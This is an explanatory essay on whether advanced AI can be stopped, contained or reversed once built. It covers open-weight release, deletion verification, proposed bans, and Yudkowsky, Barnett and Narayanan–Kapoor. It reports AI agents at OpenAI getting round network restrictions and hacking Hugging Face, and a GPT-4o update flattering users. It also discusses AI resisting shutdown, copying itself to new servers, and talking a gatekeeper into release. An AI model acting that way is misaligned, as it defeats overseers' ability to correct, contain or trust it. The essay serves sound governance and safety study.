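# Whether advanced AI could be reversed or contained once it is built, and who could stop it

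## What it means to reverse, contain or stop an AI system

The debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is reversible concerns whether people could take back an AI system, or the knowledge of how to make one, and who could do it: the company that built the system, the firm that owns the computers, a government, or several governments together. On 30 November 2026, three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called for strict limits on their own industry, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an article on the news site Axios. The article quotes a memo in which OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned that even if they succeeded in giving an AI exactly the aims they intended, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

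Two common views about stopping AI treat it as one thing that is either loose or under control. The first is that a technology cannot be withdrawn once it is released. *We gave AI the green light* (The Alpena News, 2026), a column whose full headline ends "and now there is no stopping it", makes roughly that claim about AI. The second is that someone should simply install a kill switch, an idea that *Why calling for a 'kill switch' is the wrong way* (Wintermeier, 2026) rejects as too simple.

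### Four claims in one phrase

Saying that advanced AI "cannot be put back in the box" can mean that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build it, that nobody can recall the copies, that nobody can overpower the system, or that society can no longer do without it. These claims depend on different facts, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

The best-known version of the claim that knowledge cannot be undone comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that cannot be put back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." To show how hard knowledge is to suppress, Bostrom imagines that an atomic bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. A government that learned of this might ban nuclear physics, but out-of-work physicists would guess why, employees would leak the secret,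 and scientists abroad would discover it themselves. Even if civilisation collapsed, survivors would remember the method or their descendants would rediscover it.

Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. People have known how to build the bombs since the 1940s, but Bostrom counts only nine states with nuclear weapons and no private group believed ever to have had one. He credits this partly to treaties. So the first claim can be entirely true and still settle little, because it also matters whether someone with the knowledge needs something scarce to use it.

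The claim about copies applies especially to software, because a copied file works as well as the original. The claim about overpowering is more unusual because it assumes a technology that works against the people trying to switch it off. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible. Only the impossible cases fit the phrase about the box.

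Dependence can keep people from stopping an AI system even if the system doesn't resist. Gruetzemacher gives the example of people who have relied on AI systems for so long that they have lost the skills to manage without them, or cannot agree to shut them off. The off switch would still work, but using it would do too much harm.

### What there is to switch off

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one simple processing unit in a network acts on another. During training, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands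 of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running a model, also called inference, means passing a request through the finished weights to get an answer. This takes far fewer chips than training did, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do it without the developer's help or permission. Chips and machine time, whether used for training or running, are called compute. The difference between the compute needed for training and for running has narrowed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains have come increasingly from using extra compute when the model is run. A thief with a few machines could therefore have the whole model and still get less out of it than its owner does. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time.

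Developers can keep a model's weights on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet, which makes it a closed model. Or they can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. ChatGPT is a system of several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing around them, and a developer can add filters to such a system to block harmful requests or answers. Those filters sit outside the model, so anyone who downloads only the weights can run the model without them.

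An AI agent is a system that takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction, for instance by writing and running code. An operator can stop a chatbot by declining the next request, but to stop an agent, the operator has to interrupt work in progress and perhaps also find out what the agent has already started on other machines.

### One faulty model, two outcomes

Stopping an AI system means ending its activity, regardless of what happens to its effects or the knowledge used to build it. Containing it means keeping the system, or the ability to build it, in known places and under the control of known people or organizations. Reversing it means returning things to roughly how they were before the system existed.

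Suppose a company discovers that a model it launched last month is good at helping criminals break into computers. If the company hasn't released the model's weights, it can take the model off its servers that afternoon, which stops it. The model is also contained, provided no employee or intruder has copied the weights. But it is only partly reversed, because the break-ins have already happened, the criminals still have whatever code the model wrote for them, and the company's engineers still know how to build another.

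If the company had published the weights of the same faulty model, it could take down its download page and switch off the copies on its own servers, but every other copy would keep working. A corrected version would help only those who chose to install it. To stop the remaining copies, someone would have to find each holder and persuade or compel them to delete the file.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) draws the same contrast. A careful developer can patch a closed model or pull it from distribution, whereas open weights can spread "quickly and irreversibly" and no one can monitor their use centrally. Safeguards inside an open-weight model do not last long either, because users can remove them by fine-tuning, a short course of further training. People have already produced thousands of open-weight text models with safeguards deliberately disabled.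 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats release as irreversible, and lists tools for tracing harmful models already in circulation among its research priorities.

A system can also be contained without being stopped for good. In Gruetzemacher's plan for an AI that has escaped human control, responders first cut it off from the data centres, networks and power it depends on. He calls this step "containment", though it overlaps with what most people would call stopping. Responders then have to eliminate the system before they lift the restrictions, because it might have left dormant copies on other devices and could restart from them.

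"Loss of control" usually refers to a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Writers disagree about whether the term implies that the loss is permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for recovery, while under several others there is no clear way to regain control. They propose three degrees of severity: a "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain; a "bounded" loss of control, which is hard but possible to contain; and a "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. Someone who says that loss of control is irreversible may therefore be stating part of their definition rather than a finding about AI.

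### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting to see what a technology does before deciding whether to restrain it can make it harder to restrain. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology policy scholar David Collingridge argued that early in a technology's life, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know about the harms, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Control becomes harder through what Collingridge called entrenchment, as people arrange other things around the technology. For example, a city that has grown up around the car cannot give up cars just by passing a law.

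Collingridge thought that changing an established technology was costly and slow, but not impossible. The political theorist Langdon Winner, also writing in 1980, went further and held that the original flexibility vanishes "for all practical purposes" after the first commitments. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) applies this passage to AI. Collingridge looked for remedies. He asked what it would cost to correct a decision if it proved mistaken, and called this the decision's control cost. Where nobody could know that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs. He also wanted to keep several alternatives open and to have many small installations instead of a few huge ones. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) likewise reads him as thinking the dilemma could be overcome.

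Frontier AI does badly by his measures. His warning signs included large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he thought competition between firms or states made it even harder to change course. By one estimate, Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite this as evidence that investors are now betting on speed. A few enormous data centres would be ruinously expensive to close, but they are much easier to find than a million laptops.

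AI also strains some of the dilemma's assumptions. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three, about time, about knowledge, and about power and the actors who hold it. The assumption about time looks doubtful for open-weight models. Collingridge pictured a technology becoming established over years, with some warning, whereas published weights may be beyond recall within days, before anyone depends on them or has learned much about their effects. As for power, his case studies included high-rise buildings, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, where resistance to change came from people with a stake in the technology. If an AI system itself ever resisted change, that would add a difficulty he had no reason to consider.

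Governments already face a version of this problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may bring in useless or harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

### Technical and institutional control

Even if a system can be stopped, somebody has to decide to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues base their paper on the distinction between technical and institutional control. Technical control concerns whether anyone could monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Institutional control is useless without technical control, but a working off switch also protects nobody if the person beside it does not know that anything is wrong, or would need a board meeting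 to get permission.

In an incident at OpenAI, the first obstacle to stopping AI agents was a lack of information. Between May and July 2026, agents in the company's internal training and tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Authority seems to have been less of a problem once the company understood what had happened, since Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the hack.

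That pause is some evidence against the claim by Rosenbacke and colleagues that companies, capital and countries are arranged so that nobody is in a position to say no. Somebody at OpenAI was in that position, although the company was halting its own work, only briefly, and after the harm. Their argument about outsiders is stronger. Different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and at most laboratories an independent evaluator can ask, warn or publish but cannot halt anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want proof that a stop works, since they consider an authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact".

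Time matters most when a decision cannot be undone, because control then exists, they argue, only if someone can step in beforehand. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example. A company's board or a regulator can have complete control over the release before it happens and almost none afterwards.

### Who might do the stopping

Four kinds of actor might give the order, and they can reach different things.

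- The developer can withdraw a closed model, halt agents on machines it controls and suspend training. It cannot recall weights it has published, and it cannot slow a rival. The US senator Bernie Sanders addressed this actor first when he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta; Sanders asked them to pause development and warned that senators would act if they did not.
- The cloud or data-centre operator controls the machines, and can cut off a customer's compute without understanding the model at all. Some developers own their compute and others rent it, so the operator may be the developer itself or a supplier that earns its living from the developer's business.
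- A national government can compel both of them, within its borders, by measures that could run from closer monitoring to cutting networks and power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that government should have the authority to block training or releases, as VandeHei and Allen report. Parts of a country may move first: California's proposals of November 2026 include emergency shutdowns, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.
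- A group of states could act where a system runs in several countries at once. If they cannot agree, Gruetzemacher points out, the alternative is for one state to violate another's sovereignty.

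## The view that AI can only be stopped before it is built

Some people believe that neither companies nor governments could do much about a sufficiently capable AI once it exists, so it has to be stopped before anyone builds it. People held this view about ideas and inventions in general before they argued about AI.

### Thoughts that nobody can take back

In *The Physicists*, a 1962 play by the Swiss writer Friedrich Dürrenmatt, the physicist Johann Wilhelm Möbius tries to take back his own discoveries. They include a "Principle of Universal Discovery", and he is afraid of what governments would do with it. He pretends to be mad, hides in an asylum and burns his notes. But the doctor who runs the asylum copied them first and has already founded factories to exploit them, and Möbius concludes that "what was once thought can never be unthought."

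His plan fails for a narrower reason than that line suggests. Someone copied his work without his knowledge; no other scientist rediscovered the principle. The plot therefore resembles the theft of a model's weights more than the independent reinvention of AI. Samuel Matlack's essay in The New Atlantis, *The Physicists at Fifty* (2012), quotes Dürrenmatt's notes to the play: "What concerns everyone can only be resolved by everyone." In 1956 Dürrenmatt had blamed the leading atomic physicists for failing to act together and for putting themselves in the hands of politicians and soldiers.

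In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives the general argument a more exact form, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The conjecture is about what people become able to do, so blocking one route to a capability doesn't help if another is open. Even a neglected technology eventually arrives, because general advances in instruments and understanding make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

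Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to achieve however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while research in general continued. Anyone who wants a permanent ban on one kind of AI is hoping for the second outcome. They therefore cannot easily rely on the conjecture, because if it is true, a ban on its own can only delay the technology.

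Restraint could be worthwhile even if it only delays superhuman AI. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, points out that humanity can always build such systems later, once it judges them safe, but that after building them "there is very unlikely to be any going back". This asymmetry is probably the best general reason for stopping early.

This view requires some idea of where to draw the line, and Aguirre's line looks less convincing now than it once did. He wanted to keep out systems significantly more capable than the frontier models of 2023, and proposed a hard limit on training compute. He put the level needed for AI that competes with typical humans at about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. The models of 2026 are far beyond GPT-4, and developers can still withdraw them. He may have drawn the line too early, or the loss of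 control he predicted, which he expected to be progressive, may have further to go.

### Superintelligence and the single try

The best-known argument specific to AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot choose what an AI system will end up wanting, because they grow it through training instead of designing it part by part. In their view, a superintelligence that wanted something incompatible with human survival would defeat any attempt to switch it off. They conclude that no one anywhere should build one with anything like today's methods.

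In the book's online supplement, *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't lock an AI up completely and still get any use from it. If they buried its computers in a dozen metres of concrete, the AI would be safe but useless, because it has to affect the world to be of use. Even if it could talk only to one person, Alice, whose job was to build the new technology it described, she would have to do many things she didn't fully understand, and the AI would in effect be acting through her. This would be true even if the AI never manipulated Alice, although Yudkowsky thinks it could. He once bet that, playing an AI in a private chat, he could persuade the person playing its gatekeeper to let him out, and he won.

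The supplement also argues that developers won't use a box anyway. They already connect their models to the internet, let them run code and give them access to people's email, because a model with more access makes more money.

The claim that a boxed AI must be either useless or unsafe is strongest for inventions that nobody can check, and weaker for answers that people can check without trusting their source. For example, a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, whoever wrote it, so an AI that could output only such proofs would be useful while having very little influence over anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares might reply that no company would settle for proofs. This prediction about business is plausible, but it has little bearing on what a box could achieve.

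Yudkowsky's case also depends on humanity having only one attempt. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) compares building artificial superintelligence (ASI) to launching the Mars Observer, an American space probe that cost $813 million. Controllers lost contact with the probe after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Nobody could reach the probe to repair it. The space programme could launch another, but Yudkowsky expects a failed superintelligence to leave nobody to try again.

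Critics object that developers will learn from the failures of weaker systems first. The discussion under *Irretrievability* quotes several of them, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects a lot of useful feedback from experiments and trial and error. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied this, and that what matters is whether people will learn enough. They seem right about that, but the dispute then becomes how much of what developers learn from systems that could not kill everyone will hold for one that could. Another participant pointed out that historical analogies show that such a problem can be very hard, but don't show how much would carry over in the case of AI.

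### Barnett's fifteen pathways

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, who also works at MIRI, reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that mostly doesn't depend on an AI outwitting anyone. He supposes that the major governments decide further frontier development is an unacceptable risk, and asks what might by then have left them unable to restrain it. His argument is easier to examine than Yudkowsky and Soares's because most of it concerns chips, files and agreements.

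Barnett begins with the regime that governments would need. States would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute. To enforce the ban, they would gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, fit the hardware with mechanisms that reveal forbidden training, and monitor chip factories so that new chips go only to those centres. They would also restrict research that would let people train powerful models with less compute or spread the training over many sites. Each state would let the others check that it is complying. People could keep using existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous.

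The regime concentrates on training because it is easier to detect than running a finished model, which may take only a few chips. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must also monitor what people run, including on small clusters.

Barnett then lists fifteen developments that would make this regime harder or impossible, and rates how reversible each would be.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
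|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | None |
| Dangerous models | Developing them; releasing them; releasing autonomous models | None | None |
| Politics | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | AI companies' influence; states refusing verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

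Governments are currently well placed to control AI hardware, because a few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips and large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. They could lose this advantage if chips are smuggled, or if states stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to open military sites to inspectors. Barnett rates subverted monitoring as reversible, presumably because states can switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, though they would then lose the benefits of running AI.

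Training thresholds fail when a dangerous model no longer needs a large, visible cluster. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If those rates held, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one after ten or eleven years at the slow end, or less than three years at the fast end. Even the slow rate would eventually make any fixed threshold ineffective, so the regime has to restrict research as well as chips. Distributed training would also undermine the threshold, because developers could split a large run among many clusters that are each small enough to be legal.

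The worst case is a dangerous model that can obtain its own computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt when people try to shut it down. Barnett doubts that even drastic measures, such as trying to shut down the global internet, would reliably stop it.

Political change could remove the will to act even if the means remained. Companies may lobby against restraint, voters may have come to rely on AI, and a war between the United States and China would rule out the agreement the regime depends on.

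All five of the entries that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse concern knowledge or software, not chips or politics. But a reversible problem can cause an irreversible one. A state that refuses inspections this year can accept them next year, but that will be too late if someone has already trained a dangerous model.

The ratings are one author's judgement, backed by short arguments rather than measurements, and they don't always match his text. Barnett writes that widespread proliferation of AI hardware "might be effectively irreversible", yet he puts the loss of existing chips under "difficult" in the table. One could also argue for an easier rating, since chips wear out and a hidden stockpile would shrink if states controlled new production. Moving an entry or two would not change the pattern, because the case for the worst column depends mainly on how easily people can copy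 software and ideas.

### Why nobody can prove a deletion

If a company trains a dangerous model, never releases it and later regrets making it, the company can delete it. But Barnett argues that the company may have no way to prove to anyone else that it has deleted every copy.

Barnett calls verifiable deletion of a model's weights "an unsolved problem". The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training produces many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and save snapshots along the way. A tamper-proof log of the process would help, but someone might still extract the weights through a side-channel attack, which infers data from physical traces such as a chip's power use. The developer may also want a spare copy, and could make one much more easily than an outsider. Even constant surveillance might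 start too late to catch a copy being made.

Nuclear inspectors can look for missing plutonium by comparing the amount a plant should have produced with the amount in store. A similar check would not reveal that someone had copied an AI model, because copying a file leaves the original intact.

The danger of a hidden copy depends on what its owner could do with it. Barnett thinks it very likely that a dangerous model could run on a cluster so small that no one would be monitoring it. But he accepts that some models may be dangerous only when they run on a great deal of compute, which would take large clusters that are already monitored. For those models, controlling chips could partly make up for the inability to delete every copy. It would do little about a model that could explain in a single answer how to make a deadly virus.

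How much proof a government needs also matters. A government that only wants its own companies to stop might be satisfied with an inspection and the threat of prison. Barnett is thinking of rival states that each fear the other has kept a copy, and he says his measures are less useful to governments that would accept much lower assurance.

### No clear warning

Barnett doesn't expect governments to recognize the point of no return before they reach it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to tell when a system could drive AI research by itself, and developers don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. He therefore wants governments to take early, inexpensive steps that wouldn't halt AI development: finding existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring, making companies report capabilities and incidents, and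 beginning talks between the United States and China.

This kind of uncertainty is a good reason for precautions that require little sacrifice, but a weaker reason for those that require a lot. It would have supported acting at almost any time in the past decade, and it doesn't establish how early governments would need to act. It is also possible that they have already missed their chance.

Companies may already have built a model that meets Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous". The definition covers models that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. On 5 November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed since an earlier period, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research and development, according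 to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). If that use counts as substantial help, companies have already done something that Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse. Excluding it would require a threshold for substantial help, and Barnett says nobody knows how to measure one.

Grouping these kinds of model together also hides a difference in what a leftover copy could do. If a model's only danger is that it helps researchers, failing to delete it would be bad, but whoever kept it would still need chips and time to train a successor. Governments could still try to deny them the chips, which is the purpose of the rest of Barnett's regime.

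### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence in the United States before it is built. "Congress should immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control," Casar said in the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

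*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban developing or deploying either kind and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules for it. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

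The bill also covers systems short of superintelligence. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. This is close to Barnett's wide definition and has the same difficulty. Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw AI already in use, because the sponsors' press release says that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Someone who thinks the precursors are the last safe place to stop might welcome that result. But a ban on possessing existing models is a form of control after building, and enforcing it would face the problem of proving that the models had been deleted.

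The new department would also supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no department could destroy a real superintelligence, and if Barnett is right, nobody could confirm that it had been destroyed. The clause makes more sense for a system that officials discover early, before it can resist or anyone has copied it.

The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. Casar has acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would direct the government to seek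 such agreements, but would not delay the domestic pause until they were reached. In November Casar suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and said it might attract some Republican support.

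## The view that AI can be corrected after it is built

Engineers and regulators made cars and aircraft safer mostly after people began using them, by finding out what went wrong and changing the design or the rules. Some researchers expect AI to become safer in the same way. They accept that some harm will be permanent, but think most mistakes will be found while they are still small enough to fix.

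Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University give the fullest statement of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They believe that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They exclude military AI from their argument.

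### Capability and power

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system far better than people at nearly everything to defeat any attempt to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, or what a system can do, from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that power has to increase with them. An AI might be able to manage a bank better than any banker and still have no power over the bank until someone gives it access to the accounts.

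They therefore put less effort into making an AI want the right things, which researchers call alignment, and more into limiting what it can access. Most of their methods come from older branches of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. A circuit breaker halts a system automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. Designers can also make a system's actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose having a person approve every action, because that person would soon approve them without reading them, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

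They also doubt that AI will leave people far behind, since people can use AI too. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading someone to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters a lot because many safeguards rely on a human guard. Existing tests don't settle whether it is right. In one test that they criticise, participants who gave in could lose at most a £20 bonus, which would go to charity.

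The distinction between capability and power is useful, but a system can take power that nobody gave it. An AI that is good at hacking can access a bank's accounts without the bank's permission. Hacking turns capability into power more directly than most skills do, so the argument is weakest there.

### How slow adoption could give people time

Narayanan and Kapoor expect to have time for corrections because organizations take years to rearrange their work around a new technology. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to clearly raise productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults said they used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

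Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting diagnoses doctors had already made. Among self-driving car companies, Cruise expanded more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety results, lost its licence and fell behind.

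In those cases, people could tell which product had caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently. Researchers still disagree about how much harm its recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. An AI product that slowly made its users worse at judging evidence might escape correction for the same reason, even if it were easy to switch off.

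The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that controlling an AI is enough without aligning it. Even slow adoption offers no protection against criminals, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), because an attacker does not have to wait for an organization to change its habits. Their answer to misuse therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up.

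### Resilience

They call their strategy for keeping up "resilience", the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. It consists of many fairly ordinary safeguards. Companies would improve email filters and browser warnings to protect people from AI-written scam emails. Governments would require better screening of synthetic DNA orders and track dangerous materials to make biological attacks harder. Hospitals, schools and power grids would get help finding and fixing weaknesses in their software. These measures would work whichever model an attacker used, and some would work against attackers who used no AI.

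The alternative is nonproliferation, or limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. Kapoor and Narayanan think it relies too heavily on one barrier, which a stolen model or a cheaper training method could break. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. If restrictions can delay wider access by only a few months, they argue, it is urgent to use that time to strengthen defences.

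People who hold this view cite cybersecurity as their main precedent. Early internet worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a while teenagers could bring down major websites. Software companies responded by releasing repairs faster, testing their programs automatically and paying outsiders who reported flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been better than unaided people at finding some kinds of flaw. This history shows that defenders can recover from a period in which attackers have the advantage, but not that they always will. Such a recovery would also be much less reassuring after an engineered pandemic than after a website failure.

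Resilience and prevention can be pursued together. Gruetzemacher considers resilience urgent precisely for cases in which people could not regain control of an AI, because they would have to reduce what it could attack before it escaped. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy because damaging incidents may become a persistent feature of life with AI.

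The two strategies conflict over open-weight models. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting competition, including through open releases, though they admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They want policymakers to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but a government that changed course could stop only later releases.

Governments have also done little of what resilience requires. Kapoor and Narayanan blame this partly on the difficulty of getting many American agencies and legislators to act together. They warn that without heavy investment in resilience, policymakers may have to take the extraordinary measures that the two writers oppose.

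### Withdrawals at OpenAI

OpenAI has withdrawn widely used models several times, sometimes within days and sometimes after a long delay. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the new version flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

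This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would hope for, and it was possible because OpenAI had never released the weights. The company's later explanation of how it missed the error before release is less encouraging. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' approval, which probably weakened the safeguards against flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. The fault was obvious partly because it was so exaggerated, and milder flattery might have pleased users and gone uncorrected.

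GPT-4o took longer to retire. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had become emotionally attached to the older model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In January 2026 the company announced a new retirement date and said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February despite further protests.

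The protests had delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months. OpenAI was technically able to switch the model off at any time, but it waited because customers objected. A hospital or a tax office that had reorganised its work around a model would have much stronger reasons to object. People defended GPT-4o because they liked how it talked to them, whether or not it had any wish to survive.

One way to limit this kind of dependence is to build AI that helps people do their work instead of doing it for them. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that nothing in the technology makes full automation inevitable. Their concerns are mainly economic and technical, but workers who kept their skills could also manage better if someone had to switch the AI off.

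### Chips, power and repair

Another reason to expect people to keep control is that AI runs on machines that people build, power and repair. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the restarts, but it could not replace a broken chip. Data centres also need electricity and cooling, and replacement chips come from factories that depend on specialised machines and materials from many countries. If an AI wiped out humanity today, the hardware it runs on would probably fail soon afterwards.

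That is a good reason to think an AI with long-term aims would need people for now, but a weaker reason to think those people could stop it. Technicians might keep repairing a data centre because they were paid to and had noticed nothing wrong. Chips can last for years, so waiting for them to wear out would be a very slow way to shut a system down. Better robots could also gradually take over the repairs.

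Michael Vermeer and colleagues also considered physical dependence in a RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate).

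The researchers thought nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, because people are so numerous and widely scattered. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that they considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. Still, a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and to kill the rest, an AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. To make the planet uninhabitable through geoengineering, it would need to produce powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it.

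In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer set out what an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough. It would also have to survive without human support, because it would still have work to do after society began to collapse. Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would be extremely difficult to cause, but could not rule it out.

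This offers some reassurance about extinction but much less about control, because an AI could become impossible to stop even if it killed no one. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that once an AI was in control, it would be in no hurry and could order some people to make weapons or kill others. If so, an AI could take power while it still depended on human workers, and would need to become independent of them only before it got rid of them. RAND's requirements are more useful as a list of things to watch for and prevent, since people can notice when someone connects an AI to a weapons system or a chemical plant.

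### The incidents of 2026

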